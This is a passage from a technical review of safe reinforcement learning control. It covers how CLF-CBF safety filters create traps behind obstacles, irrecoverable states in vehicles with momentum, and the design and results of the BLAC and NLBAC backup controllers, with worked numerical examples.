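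If the obstacle is an ellipse instead of a circle, extending 1 metre from its centre along the robot's path and 3 metres across it, its radius of curvature at (1, 0) is 3²/1 = 9 metres. The goal is still 4 metres from the near face, so the rate is 4/9 − 1, or about −0.56 per second. A robot that arrives off the line slides back toward it, halving its sideways distance about every 1.25 seconds, so the trap is stable. A flat wall has an infinite radius of curvature, so the rate is −1 and the trap is stable however far away the goal is.

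The same result follows from the distance to the goal. The points at distance D from the goal form a circle of radius D. If the obstacle curves more sharply than this circle, sliding sideways brings the robot closer to the goal. If the obstacle is flatter, sliding sideways takes the robot further away, and a controller that always reduces the distance brings it back.

The ellipse also has two other resting points, at about (0.38, 2.78) and (0.38, −2.78), where the command again points straight into the surface. The ellipse curves sharply there, with R about 1.03 and D about 4.37, so both points repel the robot. A robot that touches the near side anywhere between them slides to the stable trap in the middle. The two points are 5.56 metres apart on an obstacle 6 metres wide, so the trap catches almost every robot that runs into the near side. Moving the goal further away brings the two outer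 points closer to the middle. At D = 9 all three points merge, and beyond that only one repelling point remains.

A trap that repels the robot weakly can still delay it for a long time. With the goal 10 metres from the near face of the ellipse, the drift rate is 1/9 per second, and a robot 1 millimetre off the line takes about 41 seconds to drift 10 centimetres.

### How many traps a filter creates

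Mestres and colleagues prove that if a system in the plane has one bounded obstacle, and each trap is either stable or a saddle point, the number of traps k is odd. Of these, (k + 1)/2 are saddle points and (k − 1)/2 are stable. For example, the round obstacle has one saddle point, and the ellipse with D = 4 has two saddle points and one stable trap. If the safe set is bounded instead, like a room without obstacles, the number of traps is even and half of them are stable.

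When an obstacle is bounded, a smooth safe controller always fails to reach the goal from at least one starting point. Some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right. If the command changes smoothly between neighbouring positions, a robot that starts somewhere between these two groups must pass on neither side. At best, an engineer can design a smooth controller so that every remaining trap repels nearby robots.

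A filtered system may also have a whole line of traps. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, the command affects only one of two coordinates, and the boundary has a flat stretch one unit long. Every point on this stretch is a trap for every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter.

A controller can also fail without the state coming to rest. In a three-dimensional example, the state circles forever on the surface of a ball of radius 1, on the side facing away from the goal. The orbit has a radius of about 0.92 and exists for any choice of h and α. In the plane, a high enough linear CBF gain rules out such cycles. Mestres and colleagues also show that if a linear system has fewer commands than state variables, then for some safe set, every controller lets certain trajectories that start in the set grow without limit.

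### Traps created by the slack variable

A filter without a CLF condition creates traps only on the boundary of the safe set. The quadratic program that includes a CLF condition with slack can also create them in the interior, far from any obstacle. Its objective combines the effort of a command with the penalty p for lost progress, so the command that minimizes it may make too little progress even where another action could satisfy both constraints.

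Tan and Dimarogonas give an example in which the system's own motion carries a robot away from its goal at a speed equal to its distance from the goal. The program pushes the robot back, but pushing harder takes more effort. The push and the drift balance at √(2/p) from the goal, which is 1.41 metres for p = 1 and 0.14 metres for p = 100. A larger p moves the resting points closer to the goal but never onto it.

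In the second example, the command sets the acceleration of a robot whose position and velocity must stay within an oval region. When p is above 16/105 (about 0.152), the program has two unwanted resting points inside the region. They are 2.73 units from the goal position for p = 1 and 0.86 units for p = 10. Below that threshold these points disappear, but in a simulation with p = 0.1 the robot stopped at two points on the safety boundary.

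Tan and Dimarogonas prove that changing p does not remove a boundary trap if V and h increase in the same direction there and the system's own motion does not raise h. They simulated a round obstacle of radius 2 whose centre is 4 units from the goal. For every p they tried, one trajectory ended on the obstacle's far side, 6 units from the goal, and all the others reached the goal. The curvature argument explains why only one trajectory was trapped. Here 6/2 − 1 is 2, so the trap repels any robot that is even slightly off the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre.

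### Several barriers

Two obstacles that each repel a robot on their own can form a stable trap together. Suppose two round obstacles of radius 1 have their centres at (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), and the goal is at (−3, 0). The obstacles overlap, leaving a notch at (0.6, 0) on the side facing away from the goal. At the notch, the policy proposes the command (−3.6, 0). The upper obstacle blocks motion up and to the left, and the lower one blocks motion down and to the left, so the filter cancels the whole command. A robot that slides slightly up or down returns to the notch because the surface slopes toward it on both sides. The notch catches any robot that touches the side facing away from the goal at a height between about −1.06 and 1.06.

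Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) prove in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* that a trap is always stable if as many barriers meet there as the state has dimensions and their gradients are independent. In the plane, this takes two barriers. Each barrier removes one direction in which the system could drift away, so none remains at such a point.

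If fewer barriers meet, stability depends on the remaining directions. For systems that don't move without a command, Reis and colleagues extend the comparison of D with R by comparing the curvature of the CLF with a weighted sum of the barriers' curvatures. In their three-dimensional simulation, the surfaces of two overlapping ellipsoids cross in a ring, and the system comes to rest at the top of the ring.

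Merging overlapping obstacles into one smooth barrier does not remove the trap in the notch. The merged surface curves inward there, so R is negative and the drift rate is below −1.

### Changing the quadratic program

Tan and Dimarogonas remove the interior traps with a small change to the program. They first choose a nominal controller that satisfies the CLF condition everywhere when there are no obstacles. The program then penalises the difference between its command and the nominal one, instead of the size of its command. This penalty is zero when the two commands match, so the optimal slack is zero away from obstacles. They prove that the goal is the only resting point in the interior, and that all trajectories that start close enough to the goal converge to it.

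The method requires only a valid CLF, a valid CBF and a mild smoothness condition. It also removes boundary traps where the command has no immediate effect on h. But it does not remove the kind of trap that occurs behind a round obstacle, and Tan and Dimarogonas caution that cycles may remain too.

They also discuss an earlier method that adds another barrier constraint to the program to exclude boundary traps. But the enlarged program may have no solution, so instead of stopping safely, the robot may reach a state where the program returns no command.

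Another proposal is to disturb the constraints slightly, which can break the deadlock. However, *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria* notes that this also alters the safety constraint. If the deadlock is on the boundary of the safe set, the disturbance may push the system out of it.

### Forcing the system off the boundary

A strict barrier condition requires ḣ to be greater than −α(h), so h must rise on the boundary and the system can't rest there. Han, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Eliminating Persistent Boundary Residence via Matrosov-Type Auxiliary Functions*, explain why a unicycle can't always satisfy this condition. If the robot is beside an obstacle and faces along its surface, driving forward does not change its distance from the obstacle at first, and turning does not move it. No command makes h rise, so the strict condition has no solution. BLAC can avoid this difficulty by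 measuring distance from a point ahead of the robot, which moves sideways when the robot turns.

A quadratic program also can't enforce a strict inequality, so the engineer has to add a small margin ε and require ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ε. This may leave the program without a solution. Even when a solution exists, the margin may only shift where the robot gets trapped. In the round-obstacle example with α(h) = h and ε = 0.1, the robot stops where h is 0.1, about 5 centimetres from the obstacle.

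Han and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, under which the system may touch the boundary but not stay near it. They introduce an auxiliary function W whose value stays between −M and M. During each visit to the region near the boundary, W must either rise or fall throughout, at a rate of at least η. Since W can change by at most 2M, each visit lasts no longer than 2M/η. With M = 1 and η = 0.5 per second, the system has to leave within 4 seconds. However, the system may return any number of times, so the method does not guarantee that it reaches the goal. The engineer must also find a suitable W and ensure that the system stays within a bounded region.

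### Reshaping the CLF

Since a trap's stability depends on how V curves compared with the obstacle, an engineer can change V instead of the safety constraint. For the ellipse, suppose V counts sideways distance less than distance along the path:

V = ½((x₁ + 3)² + w x₂²), with w below 1.

If the policy moves in the direction that reduces V fastest, the pull back toward the line weakens from y to wy, and the drift rate becomes D/R − w. With D = 4 and R = 9, the trap repels if w is less than 4/9. Setting w to 0.3 also removes the two outer resting points, so only one repelling trap remains, but the robot then corrects sideways errors in open space at a rate of 0.3 instead of 1.

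*On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria* develops this idea into a controller that changes the shape of V smoothly as the system moves. It calls a CLF and a set of CBFs compatible if together they create no stable resting point except the goal. Elsewhere, "compatible" usually means that in every state some permitted action satisfies both the CLF and the CBFs. With the original V, the round-obstacle pair meets the first definition, because its only trap repels, but not the second, because no permitted action satisfies both constraints at (1.2, 0).

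The paper derives its conditions for quadratic CLFs and CBFs in two kinds of system: linear systems, and systems that stay still without a command and can move in every direction. BLAC's L is a neural network, so these conditions don't apply to it.

Reis and colleagues also describe a method that maps irregular obstacles to spheres, which removes stable traps in practice. But the map depends on the shape of each obstacle and can be hard to compute. Another method uses a neural network to predict how long the system will stay deadlocked, and adjusts the CBF's α to shorten that time. Mestres and colleagues' theorem limits how much adjusting α can help, at least for a filter without actuator limits. In such a filter, α affects neither the position of a trap nor its stability, though it can still change which paths lead to the trap.

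### What exploration noise can and cannot do

The randomness of BLAC's actions is enough to free the robot from a repelling trap, because any sideways error there grows by itself. Behind the round obstacle, a random displacement of 1 millimetre gets the robot moving around the obstacle within two seconds.

Han and colleagues point out that small disturbances and imperfections in the implementation generally do not remove the deadlock, because the system returns to a stable trap after any small displacement. To leave the ellipse's stable trap, the robot has to travel 2.78 metres sideways and pass one of the outer resting points, while the command drives it back along the surface at up to about 0.85 metres per second. A steady sideways push stronger than this would free the robot, but random pushes that change direction at every step mostly cancel out. A long enough run of pushes in the same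 direction could still occur by chance, but the expected wait becomes very long as the noise gets weaker.

Escaping the trap requires either large, sustained noise or a change of controller. BLAC's backup controller starts from the largest allowed command, which Zhao and colleagues chose to encourage exploration, and is still subject to the barrier constraints. Switching controllers also avoids the limit on what a smooth controller can achieve around a bounded obstacle, because the command can change abruptly at the switch. Tan and Dimarogonas name hybrid control, which combines continuous motion with such switches, as one possible way to reach the goal from almost every starting point.

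## How a controller is drawn across the safety limit

A trapped robot obeys its safety constraint but stops making progress. A controller can also fail by continuing toward its target until it breaks the safety constraint. Zhao and colleagues expect this when the target moves into a dangerous region. From then on, a controller that keeps satisfying the CLF condition will eventually violate the CBF condition.

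A robot can usually go around an obstacle between it and its goal. But if the target is inside the forbidden region, no safe route reaches it, so the controller has to stop following the target. The formal problem behind BLAC excludes this case because it assumes a single fixed goal that is a safe state.

### A target beyond the limit

Suppose a system has one coordinate x, and the controller sets its velocity u directly. The system is safe where x ≥ 1, and its target is at 0. With V = ½x² and the requirement V̇ ≤ −2V, the CLF condition for positive x is

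u ≤ −x.

With h = x − 1 and a gain of 2, the CBF condition is

u ≥ −2(x − 1).

At x = 3, any velocity between −4 and −3 satisfies both conditions. At x = 2, only −2 does. Below x = 2, the conditions conflict. At x = 1.5, for example, the CLF requires an approach speed of at least 1.5, but the CBF allows at most 1.

If the controller starts at x = 3 and moves at exactly the speed the CLF requires, its position after t seconds is 3e⁻ᵗ. It reaches x = 2, where the conflict begins, after about 0.4 seconds and crosses the safety limit after about 1.1 seconds, still moving at 1 unit per second.

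A controller that switches to the CBF condition at x = 2 slows the system before it reaches the limit. The system's distance from the limit then shrinks as e⁻²ᵗ and never reaches zero.

The compromise that training tends toward is unsafe here. With equal penalties, it is u = 1 − 1.5x, halfway between the two limits. A system that follows this rule from x = 2 crosses the safety limit after about 0.9 seconds and comes to rest at x = 2/3, inside the forbidden region.

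If the target moves, the conflict can begin while the target is still safe. Suppose the system is exactly on a target that moves toward the limit at 0.5 units per second. To stay on the target, the system has to match its speed, but the CBF allows that speed only down to x = 1.25. The target leaves the safe set half a second later. A faster target causes a conflict further from the limit, but the conflict still begins half a second before the target leaves the safe set, because that interval equals one divided by the gain.

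### The five-car task

BLAC's car-following task has five cars in a line on a straight road. The controller sets the speed of the fourth car and should keep it 9 to 10 units behind the third. The first car repeatedly speeds up and slows down, and the second and third brake when the gap in front of them falls below 6.5 units. The fifth car brakes when it is less than 13 units behind the third and does not react to the fourth.

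The fourth car earns a bonus of 1.5 at every step in which its gap to the third is between 9 and 10 units, and loses reward for deviating from a preset speed of 3. The fifth car does not affect the reward, only the safety constraints, which require the fourth car to stay at least δ from the cars in front of and behind it.

Suppose the fifth car is 13 units behind the third. If the fourth car stays in its target range, 9 to 10 units behind the third, it is only 3 to 4 units ahead of the fifth. If δ is 3.5, for example, the rear half of that range is unsafe, and the whole range becomes unsafe once the third and fifth cars are less than 12.5 units apart.

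The fourth car's target is in effect a point 9.5 units behind the third car, and when the third car slows down, this point gets closer to the fifth. Suppose the third car slows to 1 unit per second while the fifth still drives at 3. To hold its gap, the fourth car must also slow to 1, and the fifth then approaches it at 2 units per second. With a gain of 1, the CBF constraint allows this only while the distance between them exceeds δ by at least 2 units. After that, the fourth car has to speed up and give up the bonus. It has room to speed up because it is 9.5 units behind the third car and needs only 3.5.

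Stopping would not prevent a collision here, although it would among fixed obstacles. If the fourth car stops and the third drives on, nothing causes the fifth to brake, so it runs into the fourth. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* defines a weaker guarantee, called passive motion safety, for robots that can't rule out every collision. It guarantees that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. The fourth car would meet this standard by stopping, even though the fifth would hit it.

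*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) uses an earlier version of the task. In that version, the reward did encourage the fourth car to keep its distance from the other cars, but only as a soft constraint. Two standard learning algorithms without a control barrier function (CBF) had collisions in almost all trials, even late in training.

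Rules for real cars also allow the gap to fall below its target temporarily. Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems (text reproduced on Lexploria), if another vehicle cuts in and the minimum gap is lost, the system must restore it at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary.

### Momentum and stopping distance

In BLAC's version, the fourth car can change its speed instantly. In NLBAC, Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with acceleration as the command, so the car needs time and distance to slow down.

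A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds and travels v²/(2b) in that time. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. GRVA's *UN R157* (2021), a proposal from the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, gives the same rate as the minimum braking performance for buses and heavier lorries, so these vehicles may brake no harder than the car in this example.

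Now suppose this car is 8 metres from a stationary obstacle. It has not hit anything, so this is not yet a violation. But even if it brakes as hard as it can from this moment, its speed at the obstacle is

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 8) = √20,

or about 4.5 metres per second. The impact comes after about 1.1 seconds. Braking is still worthwhile, because it removes four fifths of the car's kinetic energy, but on a road with no room to swerve it cannot prevent the collision.

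### Irrecoverable states

The car 8 metres from the obstacle is in an irrecoverable state, because no action can prevent the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates such states with a car that is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) defines a similar concept in robotics, the set of states from which a collision will eventually occur whatever the robot does. For a robot with momentum, this region grows with the square of the speed. At 20 metres per second, the car in the example needs 40 metres to stop instead of 10. If a system stops as soon as the command is zero, the region is no larger than the obstacle. This is why the system with one coordinate could still avoid crossing the limit from any point before it, even where its constraints conflict.

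Moving obstacles enlarge the set of irrecoverable states, so the definition in *Inevitable collision states* covers the motion of both the obstacles and the robot. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) adds the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot brakes, and a buffer chosen by experiment, to the robot's braking distance. If the obstacle approaches the car at 3 metres per second, it covers 6 metres during the 2 seconds of braking, so the car needs 16 metres even without a buffer.

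A delay before braking increases the distance the car needs to stop. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) describes a robot controller that its developers mathematically proved safe. The controller assumes the worst case, in which the robot accelerates as hard as it can for a full reaction time before braking, while obstacles approach at top speed. Suppose the car has a reaction time of half a second and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second before it starts to brake, then travels another 12.1 metres while braking. It therefore needs about 17 metres to avoid a stationary obstacle, and about 25 to avoid one approaching at 3 metres per second.

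### How long before the violation

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines a state as k-irrecoverable if the system will reach a violation within k steps, whatever the controller does. NLBAC's car-following task uses steps of 0.02 seconds. With steps of this length, the car 8 metres from the obstacle is 56-irrecoverable, because full braking delays the impact the most, by 1.1 seconds.

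Thomas and colleagues assume that once the system enters an irrecoverable state, a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps, H*. A car's stopping time determines H*. At speeds of up to 10 metres per second, H* is about 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, so a controller with an accurate model has to look only about 2 seconds ahead.

The delay also makes the mistake harder to learn from, since the car continues to earn reward until the collision. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty has to be to outweigh this. In their analysis, the system never leaves a violation once it occurs and loses C at every later step. The best policy then always avoids irrecoverable states if a safe action exists and

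C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 when violations follow within 10 steps, but about 1.73 when they may take 100. This guarantee concerns the best policy, which training may not find.

### Why the conflict can come too late

Waiting until the constraints first conflict to call a backup controller may be too late for a car. It works for the system with one coordinate because that system can slow down immediately.

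Suppose an engineer reuses the CBF from that example for the car, with h equal to the gap in metres and a gain of 2. The condition allows an approach speed of up to twice the gap. If the task requires a steady 10 metres per second, the car can satisfy both conditions until the gap is 5 metres. But the car needs 10 metres to stop, so a collision becomes inevitable half a second before the constraints conflict. If the backup starts braking fully at 5 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

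A lower gain would make the constraints conflict sooner. At speed v, they conflict when the gap is v divided by the gain, which leaves enough room to stop only if the gain is at most 2b/v. For this car, the highest suitable gain is 1 at 10 metres per second and 0.5 at 20 metres per second, and any delay in the switch lowers it. The engineer can also build the braking distance into h, so that the safe set contains no irrecoverable states. Both designs depend on how hard the car can brake, which may change with the load or the road surface.

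In more complicated systems, irrecoverable states are difficult to identify. An engineer can usually list the violations, but Thomas and colleagues point out that finding the states that lead to them requires knowledge of the system's dynamics. LaValle describes an aircraft that flies into a cave with many corridors. If no path through the cave is safe, every state inside it is irrecoverable, and so is any state outside from which the aircraft can't avoid flying in. He writes that there is no practical way to determine the region of irrecoverable states accurately, and that the problem gets worse with more momentum and obstacles.

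Some methods learn safety or stability functions from data instead. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), the main challenge is learning these functions reliably and making them work beyond the training data.

### Trapped and irrecoverable systems compared

A trapped system breaks the stability constraint but remains safe. LaValle makes the same distinction with a car that has entered a dead-end alley and can't reverse. The car will never get out, but it can stop and wait, so he places it outside the region of inevitable collision. A system that follows its target across the limit breaks the safety constraint, though it may satisfy the stability constraint until then.

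A trap is also easier to notice in time than a crossing. In the NLBAC paper, Zhao and colleagues call a trap easy to detect, since the robot stays near the same place for a while without reaching its goal. A count of violations includes a crossing only after it has happened, and the usual measures may look good until then. For example, a car that is 9 metres from an obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second has a positive h and is making fast progress, but it can no longer stop in time.

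A backup controller can wait several seconds before freeing a robot trapped by a fixed obstacle, and the delay loses only time. In the system with one coordinate, the backup has about 0.7 seconds between the first conflict and the violation. In the car example with a gain of 2, the last chance to brake comes half a second before the conflict, so the backup has to act on a prediction of the conflict.

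## Backup controllers that put safety before stability

When a controller's constraints conflict, it has to break one of them, and its designer can choose in advance which one. The simplest way is to rank the constraints in a single quadratic program (QP). BLAC and NLBAC instead rank them with a separate backup controller.

### A hard safety constraint in one program

The usual ranking keeps the CBF condition as a hard constraint, which no solution may break, and adds a slack variable s to the CLF condition. At (1.2, 0) in the round-obstacle example, this program is

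minimise ½|u|² + ps² subject to 4.2u₁ ≤ −8.82 + s and 2.4u₁ ≥ −0.44.

For any penalty p above about 0.003, the solution is u₁ = −0.18 with no sideways motion. The robot approaches the obstacle exactly as fast as the CBF allows. V falls at 0.77 per second instead of the required 8.82, and the slack equals the difference.

At (1.2, 0.5), half a metre to the side, the program with p = 1 returns about (−2.15, 4.47), which takes the robot up and around the obstacle. The slack is 2.15, even though a faster command would satisfy both conditions, because the objective penalizes effort as well as lost progress.

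When the robot is on the line directly behind the obstacle, the program never produces sideways motion. The robot is about 1 centimetre from the edge after three seconds and comes to rest there. The hard safety constraint keeps this robot from crossing the limit but leaves it stuck behind the obstacle.

### Slack on both constraints

A designer can also add slack to the safety constraint, so that the program always has a solution. The ranking then depends on the prices. Suppose a squared shortfall costs 100 times as much for safety as for progress, and control effort costs nothing:

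minimise s_L² + 100s_B² subject to u₁ ≤ −2.1 + s_L and u₁ ≥ −0.18 − s_B.

The solution is the weighted average of the two limits, about −0.20, so the robot approaches 0.02 metres per second faster than the CBF allows. If the penalty weight on safety is w times the weight on progress, the excess is 1.92/(1 + w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

If the robot follows this rule all the way along the line, it crosses the edge at 2 centimetres per second and stops about 2 centimetres inside the forbidden region. A margin around the obstacle might cover such a small error, but the size of the error depends on how strongly the constraints conflict as well as on the penalty. If the goal is further away, the CLF requires more speed and the robot goes deeper into the region.

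The excess arises because the program squares the violation, which makes the penalty for a small violation almost zero. With a penalty proportional to s_B, any weight above about 3.8 would keep the action at (1.2, 0), exactly on the safety limit. A designer can also enforce a strict ranking by solving two programs in sequence. The first finds the smallest safety shortfall that any action can achieve, and the second maximizes progress among the actions with that shortfall.

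### When the hard constraint has no solution

Slack on the CLF condition does not help when every permitted action violates the CBF condition. The program then returns no command, as it would for Mousavi and colleagues' accelerating point, whose actuator is too weak. The software must still send the motors a command, but the safety proof does not cover it.

Rajabinezhad and Zuo (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs for Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems*, list the designer's remaining options as relaxing the safety constraint, changing the safe set, or giving the machine stronger actuators. Their program has a hard CBF constraint and a CLF constraint with slack, and they state that it guarantees safety only while the CBF constraint has a solution.

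In one threat model, an attacker adds false signals to the commands on their way to the actuators. The actuators receive the sum of the two, so any actuator limit has to apply to that sum. The controller must reserve some of its control authority to cancel the attack, which leaves it fewer safe actions.

Their simulations also show that a system can violate a constraint even when the program treats it as hard. In one test, a system had to keep its state x at or below 1 while an attacker pushed it upwards from the fifth second on. Under an ordinary program with a hard CBF, the system crossed the limit and became unstable because the program's model did not include the attack. Rajabinezhad and Zuo added a compensating term that grows with time, and their version kept x within the limit. Under a stronger attack, x briefly left the safe set and then returned.

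### BLAC's backup program

BLAC's backup controller solves a quadratic program that always has a solution, at the cost of a softer safety constraint. It starts from a nominal action u_nom, which the designer chooses for each task, and calculates a correction Δ to subtract from it. The machine receives u = u_nom − Δ. Zhao and colleagues define the program as

minimise ½ΔᵀQΔ + Σᵢkᵢεᵢ² − κ∇L(x)·g(x)Δ

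subject to, for each safety function hᵢ,

hᵢ(f(x) + g(x)(u_nom − Δ) + d(x)) ≥ (1 − η)hᵢ(x) − εᵢ.

The term ½ΔᵀQΔ penalizes large corrections, and the matrix Q sets how heavily each command is weighted. If the program had only this term and hard constraints, it would be an ordinary safety filter that takes u_nom as the proposed action.

The constraints are the discrete CBF conditions that BLAC also uses in training. The left side of each constraint is the value of hᵢ that the model predicts for the next state. The slack variable εᵢ lets the program violate the condition for obstacle i with a penalty of kᵢεᵢ².

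The last term of the cost contains the learned Lyapunov function L. Its gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and κ sets how much weight the cost gives to lowering L. The term has a minus sign because Δ is what the program subtracts from u_nom. Replacing Δ with u_nom − u turns the term into +κ∇L·gu plus a constant, so minimising it favours actions that lower L.

If no constraint is active, the solution is

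u = u_nom − κQ⁻¹gᵀ∇L,

which is the nominal action plus a push that lowers L. This solution requires Q to put a price on every command. Zhao and colleagues require only that Q be positive semidefinite, which would allow a correction that costs nothing. The Lyapunov term could then make that correction grow without limit.

Because the Lyapunov term is part of the objective, it cannot make the program infeasible. It also does not require any particular amount of progress, since the decay rate β from the CLF condition does not appear in the program. L may rise if the nominal action or a barrier pushes the system away from the goal.

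### Why safety is only a strong preference

BLAC's program puts slack on the CBFs and does not use the CLF as a constraint, whereas the usual program has a hard CBF constraint and puts slack on the CLF. Slack on the CBFs is useful if the backup takes over after the system has crossed a limit, or in a state where two barriers conflict, because a program with hard constraints might then return no command.

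The drawback is that safety competes with the other terms. The earlier example of the robot at (1.2, 0) shows this, with V in place of L, an identity matrix for Q, κ = 1, and a nominal action of (3, 3). In continuous time, the nominal action and the Lyapunov term together would give u₁ = −1.2, which violates the CBF constraint. The program's u₁ exceeds the limit by about 1 millimetre per second when the safety penalty weight k is 100, and by 8 centimetres per second when k is 1.

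Zhao and colleagues let the designer choose these coefficients because the right values depend on the system. L changes during training, so the same κ can give progress more weight in a later episode than in an earlier one.

The printed program also has no actuator limits. Suppose the fourth car in the car-following task is already 1 unit too close to the fifth, which drives at 3 units per second. With a CBF gain of 2, the constraint requires the fourth car to drive at 5. If its top speed is 4, the program still returns a command close to 5. The slack stays near zero, so an engineer monitoring it gets no sign that the car will violate the constraint.

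An engineer could add actuator limits to the program without making it infeasible, because the slack can absorb whatever the actuators can't deliver. The slack would then measure the real shortfall, but it would not prevent a violation in an irrecoverable state.

A quadratic program also needs constraints that are linear in the command. The car-following task meets this requirement because its safety functions are distances along the road. The unicycle's safety functions contain squared distances, so their predicted values are not linear in the command. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation around the current state or a solver that accepts quadratic constraints.

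When a robot sets its velocity directly and the obstacle is round, the linear approximation is conservative because it always underestimates the next value of h. It also rejects the earlier command that jumps across the obstacle in one coarse step, because it predicts h = −6.76, while the exact value is 2.24.

### What the nominal action does

BLAC's nominal action, u_nom, differs between the two tasks because the backup serves a different purpose in each. A trapped unicycle is safe but needs to move, so its u_nom is the largest allowed command.

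In the earlier calculation with u_nom = (3, 3), the backup returns about (−0.18, 3) at (1.2, 0), so the robot moves sideways at 3 metres per second. If the nominal action were zero, the same program would return (−0.18, 0) and drive the robot into the trap. The sideways motion comes entirely from the nominal action, since neither the CBF nor the Lyapunov term favours a side.

The backup would not reach the goal in this example. As the robot moves around the obstacle, the Lyapunov term pulls it toward (−3, 0) while the nominal action pushes it up and to the right. The robot comes to rest where the two balance, at (0, 3), 4.24 metres from the goal. The straight path from there to the goal is clear, so a primary controller that takes over at that point can finish the task.

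A unicycle robot can't move sideways. If its forward and turning speeds are both at their maximum, it drives in a circle until a barrier or the Lyapunov term changes the command. Whether this gets it out of a trap depends on the size of the circle compared with the obstacle, since a small circle could bring the robot back to the same place.

In the car-following task, the danger is a safety violation rather than a standstill. Zhao and colleagues set u_nom to zero to see whether the backup can restore and maintain safety as quickly as possible. In BLAC's version, a nominal action of zero would stop the fourth car and let the fifth run into it, so the correction has to supply all the speed the fourth car needs to stay clear.

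Because of the safety slack, this choice causes a small safety violation. Suppose the fifth car drives at 3 units per second, the CBF gain is 1, Q is 1 and k is 100. If we ignore the Lyapunov term, the fourth car also settles at 3 units per second, but 0.015 units closer to the fifth car than the limit allows. A nominal speed of 3 would remove this error, because there would be no correction for the program to penalize.

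### NLBAC's learned backup

In NLBAC, Zhao and colleagues replace the quadratic program with a second neural network, which they train alongside the primary controller. Both networks must satisfy the CBF conditions, but only the primary controller must also satisfy the CLF condition. Safety and stability therefore can't conflict in the backup's training, although two barriers may still conflict with each other.

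The backup's training problem is

minimise −E[V_p(next state)] subject to Σₓ max(0, −Φᵢ(x)) = 0 for each safety function i.

V_p is the discounted reward that the primary controller would collect from the next state on. Φᵢ is the margin by which the backup's action satisfies the CBF condition, and the sum covers a batch of stored states. The objective assumes that the backup acts for one step and then returns control to the primary controller. The same augmented Lagrangian method trains both networks, with separate multipliers for the backup.

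This objective lets the backup use the primary controller's critic, which already estimates the reward for taking an action once and following the primary policy afterwards, so NLBAC does not need to learn a second critic. NLBAC also updates the backup less often than it updates the primary controller.

In practice, the backup may act for many steps before it returns control. The one-step objective is then a poor guide, especially in a stable trap. The primary controller would bring the robot back after any single step, so every safe action has almost the same expected reward. The critic therefore can't distinguish the beginning of a detour from a useless movement.

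Zhao and colleagues use randomness to free the robot. NLBAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for varying its actions, and the designer can set a minimum amount of variation for the backup. This minimum serves the same purpose as the maximum command in BLAC.

Random actions explore more slowly than a steady push. A robot has to move 2.78 metres sideways to get past the stable trap of the ellipse. At 3 metres per second, a steady sideways command covers that distance in just under a second, while picking left or right at random every 0.02 seconds takes about 43 seconds. The learned backup lies between the two, because the network also chooses an average action for each state, which may point in a consistent direction.

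### What the learned backup gains and loses

A learned backup can handle CBF conditions that are nonlinear in the command and sets of safe actions made up of several separate pieces, which a quadratic program can't. BLAC also needs an approximate model of the system in control-affine form. NLBAC learns its model as a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network estimates the state's rate of change and a numerical solver integrates that rate to predict the next state.

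This allowed Zhao and colleagues to test machines with momentum. The model predicts as many steps ahead as a command takes to affect h, which is one for the unicycle, two for cars that control their acceleration and three for a simulated aircraft. Short predictions keep the model's errors from building up.

However, NLBAC's backup draws an action from its network's output distribution at run time instead of solving for a safe one. BLAC's program, by contrast, checks the current state against the CBF conditions before it returns a command. Training reduces NLBAC's violations over batches of stored states, but it does not guarantee that the action will be safe in a particular new state, even if a safe one exists.

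Sampling from a wide spread of actions helps a trapped robot escape, but close to an obstacle it also makes an unsafe action more likely. A safety filter after the network could remove such actions, but it would need the model and solver that NLBAC was meant to avoid.

The learned backup is also weakest at the start of training, when it is most needed, because the backup, the primary controller and the model that evaluates their constraints are all untrained. BLAC's quadratic program, by contrast, can enforce its constraints from the first episode, to the extent that the approximate model is accurate. As in BLAC, the system does not store the states that the backup visits, so the backup learns little about them.

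### BLAC's results

Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC on the unicycle and car-following tasks, with ten random seeds for each. They compared it with four algorithms that do not use CBFs. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian limit the expected total cost of a trajectory, and LAC uses a learned Lyapunov function. A fifth baseline, BAC, was BLAC without the CLF constraint.

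BLAC earned more reward than the baselines in both tasks. In the unicycle task it also reached a high reward in fewer episodes, and its reward fluctuated less. It had far fewer safety violations than the four algorithms without CBFs.

In the car-following task, violations fell quickly to zero and stayed there for both BLAC and BAC, which has no CLF constraint. The CLF constraint was therefore not necessary for safety, though it appears to have increased the reward. Zhao and colleagues treat reward as a measure of stability because the tasks give reward for approaching the goal, but this measure is indirect, since it doesn't show how many robots got stuck.

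### NLBAC's results

Zhao and colleagues tested NLBAC on four simulated tasks, which involved the unicycle, the line of cars and two flying machines. In the PVTOL task, an aircraft moving in a vertical plane has to reach a destination while avoiding obstacles and staying within a set distance of a safety pilot. The Quadrotor task uses a more realistic physics simulator and has one obstacle.

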